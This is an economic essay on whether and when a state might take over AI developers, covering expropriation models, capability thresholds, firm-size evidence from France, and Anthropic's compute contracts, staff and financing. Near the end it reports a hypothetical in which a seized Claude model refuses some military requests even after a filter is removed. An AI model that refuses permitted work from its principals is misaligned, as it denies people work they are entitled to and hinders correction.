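The discount factor in these conditions is the decision-maker's, and it can change. In *Direct Investment*, Cole and English study a small country whose output fluctuates, and find that it may seize foreign projects out of "desperation" or "opportunism". Tomz and Wright (2008) explain desperation by the high value that leaders put on money in a recession, when tax revenue is low and welfare spending is high. An opportunistic government seizes in good times, when the project earns most. In *Efficient Expropriation*, by Aguiar, Amador and Gopinath, even a wholly benevolent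 government's promise not to seize may be least believable in a recession, and the fear of seizure then prolongs the slump.

Cole and English also find that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, more investment makes seizure less likely, whereas in Thomas and Worrall's model it increases the state's temptation to seize. If Cole and English are right, small investors invest too little because each ignores how their own investment lowers the risk for everyone. A 1992 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* presents this as a possible reason for programmes that promote foreign investment.

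Elections can shorten a government's view. Suppose a state discounts next year's money at 0.96, but its leader sees only an 85% chance of still being in office and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The leader's own factor is 0.96 × 0.85, or about 0.82, which is below the 0.87 in the example. In Christensen's model, when elections are only weakly competitive, more competition makes leaders more short-sighted and raises the risk of seizure. Once voters respond strongly enough to a leader's record, the effect reverses. Institutions that can veto a seizure also lower the risk. Data on seven mineral industries in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002 largely support these predictions. *The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti, 2016) likewise finds investment riskier in politically unstable and divided countries. The United States has competitive elections, courts and a Congress, so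 by these results it should be a fairly safe place to invest, though a president can look forward to at most eight years in office.

### If the seized systems keep improving

None of these economists wrote about AI, so applying their models to an AI developer is an inference. In the example, the state gets only 8 billion a year after seizing the project because the people who made it productive have left. An AI system that can do research might replace some of them. If the seized systems could keep improving without the original researchers, the state might get, say, 18 billion a year. It would then hold back only if δ ≥ 80/82, or about 0.98, and seizing would be like borrowing at 2.5%. A government that borrows at 4% and discounts the future at the same rate has a discount factor of about 0.96, so it would hold back if it expected 8 billion a year after seizing, but seize if it expected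 18 billion.

In Eaton and Gersovitz's terms, the AI would add to the state's own supply of managers. The developer's position is close to the version of their model in which that supply is unknown, because nobody investing in a data centre can be sure how much research the resulting models will do unaided.

The jump from 0.87 to 0.98 depends on the state's share staying at 20 billion while it holds back, but a developer could offer more. The table keeps the return at 100 billion and shows how the split would have to change for a state with a discount factor of 0.95.

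| State's yearly income after seizing ($bn) | Discount factor needed if the state receives 20 a year | Least the state must receive each year | Most the developer can keep each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.87 | 13 | 87 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 22 | 78 |
| 45 | None is high enough | 48 | 52 |

A small rise in the state's offer would thus prevent seizure in the second row, and the developer would get 9 billion dollars a year less than in the first. In the third row the bargain is close to collapse. If the project cost 1,000 billion dollars and the developer also had a discount factor of 0.95, it would need about 53 billion a year to break even, so it would not build. As AI becomes better able to replace its makers, the share the developer keeps falls, and beyond some point the developer stops investing.

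The figure of 18 billion may also be too high. Seized systems would still need chips, power and customers, but some customers might not want to buy from a government, and the researchers might leave. Growth also gives the state more reason to hold back. If the return, the state's share and its income after seizing all grew by 10% a year, the discount factor needed in the second case would fall from 0.98 to 0.89, because more of the money would come later.

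The best evidence against the inference comes from manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American firms in 49 countries and did not find the built-in decline in bargaining power seen in mining and oil. Where technology kept changing and firms were part of global networks, they lost bargaining power very slowly and sometimes even gained it. AI is changing faster than any of those industries were. But those firms were strong because the next improvement would come from them, as Eden and colleagues explain, whereas the inference supposes that it would come from the seized system. Kobrin's finding is therefore reassuring only as long as developers' staff remain necessary for improving AI.

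Seizing an AI developer may also damage a state's reputation with other industries, as investors in drugs, cars or chips wonder whether they are next. In Cole and Kehoe's (1998) *Models of Sovereign Debt*, a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship loses trust in all the others. This spillover lets a government sustain far more debt than it could if creditors judged it on its debts alone. In the example, suppose that seizing the developer cost the state 10 billion a year in lost revenue from other industries. That loss, which is small for a state with a large economy, would cancel the effect of self-improving AI and return the needed discount factor to 0.87.

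*Crisis and contract breach* offers some support. It describes 34 projects with World Bank insurance in which a government took a position that raised fears of expropriation. All 34 ended without a claim, usually because the government changed its position. The paper attributes most of these outcomes to concern for reputation or to pressure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or powerful governments. However, the sample contains only successes. The United States is also one of the powerful governments, so few outsiders could press it in the same way.

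Distrust also might not spread to other industries. Schnitzer notes an old objection to reputation models of direct investment, that an investor may see a country's past treatment of others as irrelevant because projects differ so much. A government could encourage this view by presenting advanced AI as a unique danger, so that a carmaker would see no threat to itself. Schnitzer's state wants only tax revenue, but a government might also value control of a powerful model for its military use or to keep it from rivals. If that raised the immediate gain from seizure from 100 billion to 300 billion, the state would need a discount factor of 0.96 to hold back, even with the 10 billion loss of revenue from other industries.

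## What a capability threshold does to investment

In the models so far, a takeover happened by chance or because the state stood to gain from it. A state might instead act only once an AI system reaches a certain level of ability, known as a capability threshold. A developer can then avoid the takeover by keeping its systems below that level.

### Stopping just short

Take the firm from the basic model, which can spend I billion dollars on a system worth 20√I billion. Left alone, it spends 100 and gains 100. Suppose now that the state leaves it alone as long as it spends no more than 60, but takes half of the system's whole value if it spends more. Spending stands in for capability here, as if a given budget always produced the same level of ability. The firm's gain is then

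20√I − I for spending up to 60, and

10√I − I for spending above 60.

Below the threshold, every extra dollar raises the firm's gain, so it should spend the full 60. The system is then worth 20√60, or about 155, and the firm gains about 95. If it spends one dollar more, its gain drops to 10√60 − 60, or about 17. Spending further would only lower the gain, because the next dollar would bring the firm about 65 cents and each later dollar less. At 100 the gain is zero, so the firm stops at 60.

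The threshold costs the firm and the state together only $5 billion, since the last $40 billion of spending would have added just $45 billion of value. A takeover that was certain and split the value evenly would cost them $25 billion, but it would give the state a share, while under the threshold the state receives nothing because the firm never triggers the takeover. A lower threshold costs more: at $20 billion, the firm stops there and the joint gain falls to $69 billion. The firm would choose to cross only if the threshold were below about $1.8 billion, because it can gain at most $25 billion by crossing.

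These figures assume that crossing brings more of the same. A system that passes the threshold might instead be worth far more, for example because it can do work that no earlier system could. Let crossing multiply the system's value by m, so that above 60 it is worth 20m√I. The firm keeps half and gains 10m√I − I. This is largest when 5m/√I = 1, so the firm spends 25m² and gains 50m² − 25m² = 25m². It crosses only if that is at least the 94.9 it can get by stopping at 60:

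25m² ≥ 94.9, so m ≥ √3.80 ≈ 1.95.

The firm will therefore cross the threshold only if doing so almost doubles the system's value. At m = 1.95 it would spend about 95, which is above the threshold, as the formula requires.

A threshold can prevent very large improvements. If crossing it multiplied the value by 1.9, the firm and the state could together gain 361 by spending 361. The firm would still stop at spending 60, for a joint gain of 95, because the state would take half of the total value after a crossing. If the state took half of only the value above 155, the firm would gain by crossing whenever the multiplier m was above 1.

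### When one firm's progress brings a takeover for all

A government alarmed by one developer's system might take control of every developer. In that case, a firm that holds back avoids a takeover only if its rivals hold back too.

Suppose a rival will cross the threshold with probability q whatever the firm does, and the state then takes half from both. A firm that stays below the threshold keeps an expected share of 1 − q/2, so it expects to gain 20(1 − q/2)√I − I. If it crosses, it keeps half for certain.

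| Chance that the rival crosses | Firm's best spending if it stays below ($bn) | Expected gain from staying below ($bn) | Multiplier m that makes crossing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 95 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 56 | 56 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 30 | 30 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 1.10 |

As the rival becomes more likely to cross the threshold, holding back protects the firm less, so a smaller improvement is enough to make the firm cross. Suppose crossing multiplies the value of each of two identical developers by 1.3. Each does whatever it expects the other to do. Each gains 95 if both hold back and only 41 if both cross, but neither can secure the better result alone. Real rivals also take each other's customers, which makes holding back even less attractive.

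At the other extreme, an industry may consist of firms individually too small to affect when the policy changes. Maoz and Ruble (2025) model such an industry in *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*. The state raises the cost of new capacity, by ending a subsidy or adding a tax, once total capacity reaches a set level. Firms add capacity gradually at first, but at some point below that level, a mass of investment arrives at once and takes the industry straight to it. Growth then continues more slowly.

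The subsidy accounts for only part of the rush, because a smaller one happens even when the change also applies to existing firms. Maoz and Ruble explain that the new policy discourages later entrants, so firms already in the market expect less competition. New firms rush in until that advantage is gone, which brings investment forward and lowers welfare.

Their examples come from renewable energy. They quote a report in *The Economist* that American wind power took 25 years to reach 10 gigawatts but only five months in 2012 to grow from 50 to 60, partly because companies were racing to qualify for an expiring tax credit. California cut its solar rebate as statewide capacity grew, for example from $2.50 to $2.20 a watt at 70 megawatts, and installations bunched just before the cuts. But wind companies that met the deadline secured the credit, while an AI developer that crossed the threshold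 early might keep no more than one that crossed late. There are also only a few leading AI developers, so each has some influence over whether the threshold is reached. The wind and solar cases are therefore better evidence that firms respond to foreseeable triggers than that AI developers would rush towards one.

A developer that expects the state to take over the whole industry in two years, whatever the developer does, would still buy assets that pay off quickly. Suppose two assets each cost 90 billion dollars and would each earn 120 billion without a takeover, one at 40 billion a year for three years and the other at 10 billion a year for twelve years. If the state takes half of the returns from the third year on, the developer keeps 100 billion from the short-lived asset, which is a profit, but only 70 billion from the long-lived one, which is a loss. It therefore buys only the short-lived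 asset. Such an industry could race towards the threshold while neglecting anything that would pay off mainly after it.

### Vague and movable thresholds

A firm can stop just short of a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. Revenue is easy to measure, and one current proposal would apply once a company's revenue passes 200 million dollars. Capability is much harder to measure, and a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it.

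Suppose the firm knows only that the threshold lies between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. The average is still 60, but the firm stops at 40. Another billion dollars would add about 1.6 billion of value, a net gain of 0.6 billion, but it would also bring a 1-in-40 chance of losing half of a system worth 126 billion, an average loss of 1.6 billion. If the range runs from 20 to 100, the firm stops at about 31 and accepts a 13% chance that it has already crossed the threshold. Vagueness makes this firm more cautious, which a government that wanted slower development might welcome. Maoz and Ruble cite earlier work by Moretto and Vergalli, who found that uncertainty about the level of a cap on an industry's capacity can also make the industry's rush towards it smaller.

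The effect may differ when the trigger depends on events outside the firm. Pawlina and Kort (2001), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Policy Change*, model a policy change as an upward jump in the cost of investing. In the version published in 2005, the change comes when economic conditions reach a certain level, and the firm knows only the probability distribution of that level. The firm can avoid the higher cost by investing sooner. A developer whose own progress triggers the takeover can't avoid it by investing sooner, because faster progress brings the takeover nearer.

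A threshold that the state can move gives the firm little protection. Once the firm has spent 60 billion, the state can lower the threshold to 50 billion and claim half of the system's 155 billion value. A firm that is sure this will happen ignores the threshold and spends 25 billion, as it would if an even split were certain. The spending needed to cross the threshold can also fall without any change in the law. If the threshold is defined by ability, a developer will cross it with less spending each year as methods improve.

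Uncertainty about policy also gives a firm a reason to delay spending that it can't undo. Suppose a project costs 100 billion dollars and will be worth 200 billion to the firm, or only 50 billion if the state takes it over. In a year the state will announce whether it will take over such projects, and the odds are even. Building now gives an average gain of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 − 100 = 25 billion. If a year's delay lowers the project's value by 20 billion, a firm that waits gains 80 billion if the state decides against a takeover and builds nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 40 billion. So it waits, although building now would be profitable on average. It would build now only if the delay lowered the project's value by more than 50 billion, as it might if a rival used the year to get ahead.

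Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, work out what a state must do to keep firms from delaying investment. In their example, an investment costs 6 and pays the firm 1 in each of two periods, plus a subsidy that the state sets later. Good and bad times are equally likely, and subsidies cost the state twice as much in bad times. If the state could make the subsidy conditional on investing early, its cheapest plan would be to pay 8 in good times and nothing in bad times, just enough to make investing worthwhile. If it can't, the firm does better under that plan by waiting a period and investing only in good times, for an average gain of 1.5.

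The state therefore has to pay 5 in good times and 3 in bad times. The average subsidy is still 4, but it now costs the state 5.5 instead of 4. The state bears the extra 1.5 to make its policy depend less on events. The same reasoning applies to a state that puts off deciding where a capability threshold lies. It keeps its freedom to respond to events, but some developers will wait until it has decided.

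### Capability that the state cannot see

A developer that would lose half its returns by crossing a threshold has a reason to cross in secret and report a lower capability. In the original example, this incentive is weak. The firm gains 100 if it secretly spends 100 and is not discovered, and 95 if it openly stops at 60, so it would cross in secret only if the chance of discovery was below about 5%. If crossing multiplied the system's value by 1.5, that limit would rise to about 70%. Both figures assume that a state that found out would take half of the value and impose no further penalty.

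In ordinary hold-up problems, the results of hidden investment are less favourable to the investor. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, considers a buyer who can invest to raise the value of a good before bargaining over its price. The seller can't see the investment and makes all the offers. If the offers follow each other quickly, this secrecy leads the buyer to invest the efficient amount, but the seller still captures all of the gain.

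Repeated offers matter for this result. In *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, Krähmer (2024) examines the case in which the other side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Suppose a developer's system will be worth 100, or 200 if the developer secretly spends 40, and neither side gets anything if the developer refuses the state's demand. If the state could see the value, it would demand all of it, so the developer wouldn't invest.

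When the state can't see the value, it can't settle on a fixed demand. If it always asked for 100, the developer would always invest, and the state would do better asking for 200. If it always asked for 200, the developer would never invest, and the state would have to ask for 100. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. The developer invests half the time, the state asks for 200 in 60% of cases, and the developer's average gain is zero. Some investment takes place, but the developer is no better off than if the state could see the value.

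Krähmer shows that the investor does gain if each further improvement in the odds of success costs more than the last. Suppose the early steps are cheaper, so that reaching even odds of a valuable system costs 15 instead of 20, while the last step costs as much as before. The developer then comes out 5 ahead on average. Research costs may well rise like this, since new ideas become scarcer. So developers have a reason, in theory, to hide progress, but the size of their gain depends on how the state bargains and how fast research gets harder.

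### French firms with 49 employees

No country has yet taken over AI developers at a capability threshold, so the nearest evidence comes from firms that face a different legal threshold. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focuses on about 200,000 manufacturers.

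They found many firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. In their model, a manager compares the profit from staying at 49 with the best profit available after paying the extra costs, as the firm does at 60 in the example above. They estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that firms that cross the threshold grow to about 59 employees. They put the total loss at 3.4% of French national income, or 1.3% if wages could adjust fully.

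The rules also seem to affect innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied 182,347 French firms and found an unusually small share of patenting firms just below 50 employees. Firms generally patented more when their export markets grew, but this effect was much weaker for firms with 45 to 49 employees. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, with the whole reduction in incremental patents. Firms that innovated anyway tended to pursue larger advances, much as the firm in the example crosses the threshold only for a large jump in value. However, they also report that Griffith and Macartney, who compared countries, found the opposite, with stricter job protection reducing radical but not incremental innovation.

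The main challenge to this evidence is that the headcounts on the tax returns may be false. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, rebuilt each firm's size from the payroll records of individual workers, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared. At the threshold, the share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70%. Works councils became much more common at 50 declared employees but not at 50 actual employees, so under-reporting seems to have let firms avoid the duties. The firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

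Garicano and colleagues had considered false reporting and doubted that it explained much, because employers in France who lie to the tax and social security authorities risk heavy fines and prison. They also found that firms with just below 50 employees invested more per worker and had their employees work longer, about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650. Payroll data gave them similar cost estimates, because the estimates depend mostly on there being fewer firms at every size above the threshold. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) argue in reply, in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that a false headcount on the tax form carries no penalty in practice, and that the legal headcount is too hard to calculate for workers or unions to check.

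The payroll evidence strongly suggests that many firms that seemed to stop at 49 employees had grown and concealed it. This makes the French case weaker evidence that firms limit their growth to stay below a threshold, and stronger evidence that they hide it. It also casts some doubt on the patent results, which use the same tax headcounts, because some of the firms listed at 45 to 49 employees were probably larger.

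French firms may be a poor guide to AI developers. An AI developer would have a much stronger reason to stop short or hide, because a 2.3% tax on labour is tiny compared with losing half of everything. But a manager knows how many people the firm employs and can choose not to hire the fiftieth, whereas a developer may learn that a model has crossed a threshold only after paying to train it. A firm that grows too large can also shrink again, while a developer may never regain lost control. And the French rules apply to each firm separately, so the study provides no evidence on how firms behave when one rival's progress can lead to a takeover of them all.

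## What AI developers own, rent and employ

AI developers spend money on chips, buildings with a power supply, training AI models and research staff. The economic models so far treat this spending as a single sum, but a takeover would affect each part differently, depending on who owns it, how long it stays valuable, who else could use it and who has promised to pay for it.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which filed a public prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares. Anthropic mostly rents its chips, but some other developers, such as Google and SpaceX, own large numbers of them.

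### Chips

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By 10 November the company had disclosed $900.9 billion of commitments including leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and some payments run to 2045. A week earlier the total was $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion could be cancelled or depended on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Roughly three quarters of that total was therefore firm.

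The table lists the largest contracts, using Tom's Hardware's account of the prospectus and Infobae's later figure for Google. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed with Broadcom.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount ($bn) | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About 161 in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least 121 | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
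| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Amazon's own and others | At least 110 | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least 45 | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to 45 | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About 41 | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |

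Under contracts like these, a cost is sunk before the firm pays it. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A government order that stopped Anthropic from selling a model would cut its revenue but not these payments.

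The contract with SpaceX is the main exception. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported these terms, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from SpaceX's prospectus. Later agreements raised the fee to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* adds that the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. After that, giving notice would cost Anthropic about three months' fees, or roughly $9 billion, which is less than a tenth of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

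SpaceX can end the agreement just as easily. Elon Musk wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if SpaceX's own demand grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, and SpaceX trains its Grok models at one of the same sites. The short notice period protects Anthropic from having to keep paying long after a takeover, but it also lets SpaceX, a competitor, demand better terms. Short commitments usually cost more. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which it told investors was much more expensive than long contracts.

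The SpaceX deal also gives a rough rental price. SpaceX's filing describes about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If the original fee covered all of them, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per chip, or a little over $5 an hour, including the storage and networking. The contract fixes that fee until 2029, so if newer chips make computing cheaper, Anthropic will overpay unless it gives notice to end the contract.

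Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, argues that lenders undervalue the prospect of a second customer for AI chips. He compares the chips to the planes of Spirit Airlines, which are now going to another carrier after Spirit cancelled all its flights in May 2026, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). The price another user would pay for a chip depends partly on its type. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia chips because they suit a narrower group of users, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, so TPUs are the more specific asset.

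Gray's comparison works best if one customer fails while the rest of the industry does well. The most likely second users of a rack of AI chips are other AI developers. If a state took over or restricted all of them at once, they would stop buying, and the resale price would collapse just when lenders were relying on it. Strong demand hid this risk in 2026, when Anthropic's customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

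A working chip can also lose its commercial value when newer ones do the same job more cheaply, as TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* points out. The financing of Anthropic's TPUs gives some idea of how long investors are willing to rely on them.

In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Senior lenders, who are repaid first, provided about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone's funds provided $9 billion of the junior debt, at a yield above 10%. An earlier vehicle of the same kind was set to spend $35 billion on about a million TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

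If Anthropic defaults on its lease and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of what it still owes, Broadcom has promised to pay the difference. The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with $100 outstanding, assuming for simplicity that senior lenders have a claim to $72.50 of it and junior lenders to the other $27.50.

| The chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive |
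|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 72.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 0 |

Junior lenders absorb the early losses, and Broadcom absorbs the rest. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion once all the equipment is in place. Its guarantee shrinks as Anthropic pays and reaches zero after about five years. If Anthropic pays in equal installments, it will still owe 60% of the total after two years, and the guarantee will then cover 43.5% of the original sum. The lenders have thus arranged to recover their money within five years, whatever the chips are worth afterwards.

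Anthropic's shareholders lose money before any of the lenders do. The parent company has guaranteed the rent, so the lenders can pursue the whole company as well as the chips. Anthropic can also cover part of the rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. If Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% and they can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute the other owners further. A government order that reduced Anthropic's revenue could therefore also raise its computing costs.

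Those owners now include the public. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, to begin trading on 19 November. The seven founders still control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. The people who decide how much to spend would thus bear only part of the loss from a takeover. The lenders and shareholders who bear the rest can charge for that risk in advance by demanding higher interest rates or paying less for shares. Fear of a takeover might therefore raise financing costs before any executive decides to spend less.

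A state could take the chips fairly easily because they sit in known buildings. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as reported sites for the leased TPUs. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* estimates that a government could move existing capacity to another developer within weeks, if the new user could run it. Its author, jhallard, did technical work at a leading AI developer for a few years. Redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years. But a state that seized the chips instead of the company would face compensation claims from their owners, including Google, Amazon and the banks' vehicles. Anthropic could presumably claim only the value of its leases.

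### Buildings and power

Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it, so it signs separate contracts for the equipment and the building. The chip leases last five years, and the last of the large computing contracts in the table ends in 2036. Some of Anthropic's payments run to 2045, and those after 2036 are probably for sites and power.

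Some of the buildings belong to companies that started out mining cryptocurrency and had already secured large supplies of electricity. Google helps them borrow by guaranteeing the leases. It guaranteed the lease on a 360-megawatt data centre in New York for one of these companies, TeraWulf, and Morgan Stanley arranged a $3.2 billion construction bond backed by the guarantee. Google received a stake in TeraWulf in return. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google has backed ten projects totalling 2.4 gigawatts. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, but it records only $815 million of this on its balance sheet.

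If the bond pays for most of the New York site, a building costs around $9 billion per gigawatt. The earlier TPU purchase cost $35 billion for about a gigawatt. Chips are therefore the larger expense, but a building can house several generations of them.

The miners' switch to AI suggests that owners can find a new use for a site with a power supply when its first one becomes less attractive. The building cannot move, but the electricity is valuable to other data centres and perhaps to other industries. Generators are easier to move. Anthropic reportedly agreed in September 2026 to commit $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, and other companies short of power would presumably want them. A building designed for AI chips may still lose value if the whole industry shrinks, as the chips would.

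A state can control a data centre without taking it over, by withholding permits or pressuring grid operators. jhallard lists both as ways to favour developers that comply. If the tenant failed, the loss would fall first on the tenant's shareholders, then on Google where it has given a guarantee, and then on the building's owner and its bondholders. Anthropic's shareholders are exposed for longer with data centres than with chips, if the contracts are firm.

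### Trained models

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. About two thirds of its spending on rented computing therefore went towards things it owns, mainly its models and what it learned by making them.

A model's core is its weights, the numbers that training produces. They fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of theft by hackers, foreign states and its own employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A state could take a copy and leave the original, so the developer could still sell the model after the seizure. But it would lose control over who uses the model, and some of its advantage over any competitors that got the state's copy.

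That advantage does not last long. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months, so 6% to 25% of a lead would remain after two years. jhallard estimates that a model the government forced a developer to hand over would fall behind the best commercial models within three months, and could fall behind what skilled hobbyists run on their own machines within a year.

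A developer's new models reduce the value of its old ones even if its rivals don't improve. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so customers have little reason to keep paying for the older model. These estimates measure slightly different things, since a lead on tests isn't the same as revenue, but they all suggest that a model loses most of its advantage within a year or two.

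PitchBook argues that switching remains difficult for customers even after a developer loses its lead on benchmarks, because companies build Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software. The customer relationship therefore lasts longer than any one model, but it depends on the developer continuing to supply good models, which a takeover might interrupt.

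A model also loses value through ordinary sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include other developers that train their own models on Claude's answers.

A seized model may not do what the state wants, either. In a hypothetical scenario by jhallard, the Defense Department obtains the latest Claude model, which refuses some military requests. Because the refusals come from the model's training, removing an outside filter doesn't stop them, and the department has to order the developer to retrain the model. A state that had the weights but not the people who made the model would have to do the retraining itself.

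Shareholders would bear most of the loss in such a takeover. The lenders' security is the chips and the guaranteed rent, and Anthropic would still owe that rent for the computing that trained the lost model.

### Research teams and what they know

AI developers employ their research teams but do not own them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and all of them can resign. Its prospectus lists failure to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

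jhallard argues that much of what a leading developer knows is tacit, meaning that people know it but have not written it down and perhaps could not. There is no recipe for a leading model. Researchers choose the settings of a training run partly by judgment and partly by luck, and when a run disappoints, it can take careful work just to find out why. A few people in each speciality make much of the difference. A researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

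These people can leave easily. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich, so money does little to keep them. Some care a great deal about what their work is for. jhallard expects that if a government forced changes on a developer, staff would stop working late and answer messages more slowly, and the government would not notice at first. Three or four senior people would then leave within a month, and the resulting reorganization would slow everyone else. Investors would lose confidence, and the government would step in with money, demand board seats and security clearances, and end up controlling a company that was no longer among the leaders.

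This is a thought experiment, but jhallard supports it with some real cases. Meta hired top researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up with the leading American developers. That is good evidence that money alone cannot build a team, but a state that took over a working developer would already have one. The founding of Anthropic is a closer parallel, because senior OpenAI staff left over disagreements about safety and built a company that now competes with OpenAI. But OpenAI remained among the leaders, so a developer can survive losing an important group if enough of its other staff stay.

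The main reply is that AI now does much of the work. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmark tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though IBTimes UK notes that the estimate is very uncertain. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer of a developer's staff will be indispensable, and more of its methods will exist as code and records that a new owner could take.

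This reply was only partly right in late 2026. METR found no evidence that AI had, entirely on its own, made highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Writing code is only part of research, and the judgment that jhallard describes lies more in choosing what to try and working out why it failed. But thezvi interprets Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, so the company is investing heavily in making its staff easier to replace. The more it succeeds, the less a state would lose if the researchers quit after a takeover, and in the earlier calculation seizure became attractive when that loss was small.

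Shareholders would bear most of the loss if the researchers left, since much of what they paid for would leave too. The researchers would lose money on any shares they held but could be earning a salary at another developer within weeks, unless the state had taken that one over too.

### Why leaving the country is hard

A developer might try to escape a takeover by moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily prevent this. To get out of the government's reach, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and existing law covers most of these.

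Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten by executive order. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects this power to cover corporate funds and model weights. The president can use both powers without new approval from Congress, and anyone who defied the restrictions could go to prison.

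A leading developer would find it almost impossible to move its chips abroad secretly, because it would need to move millions and smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand. The cloud companies, banks and shipping firms that helped would face penalties. A developer that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would still need chips, and Washington can pressure chip manufacturers because they depend on American equipment and software. Major international banks would also refuse to serve it, since they need access to the United States.

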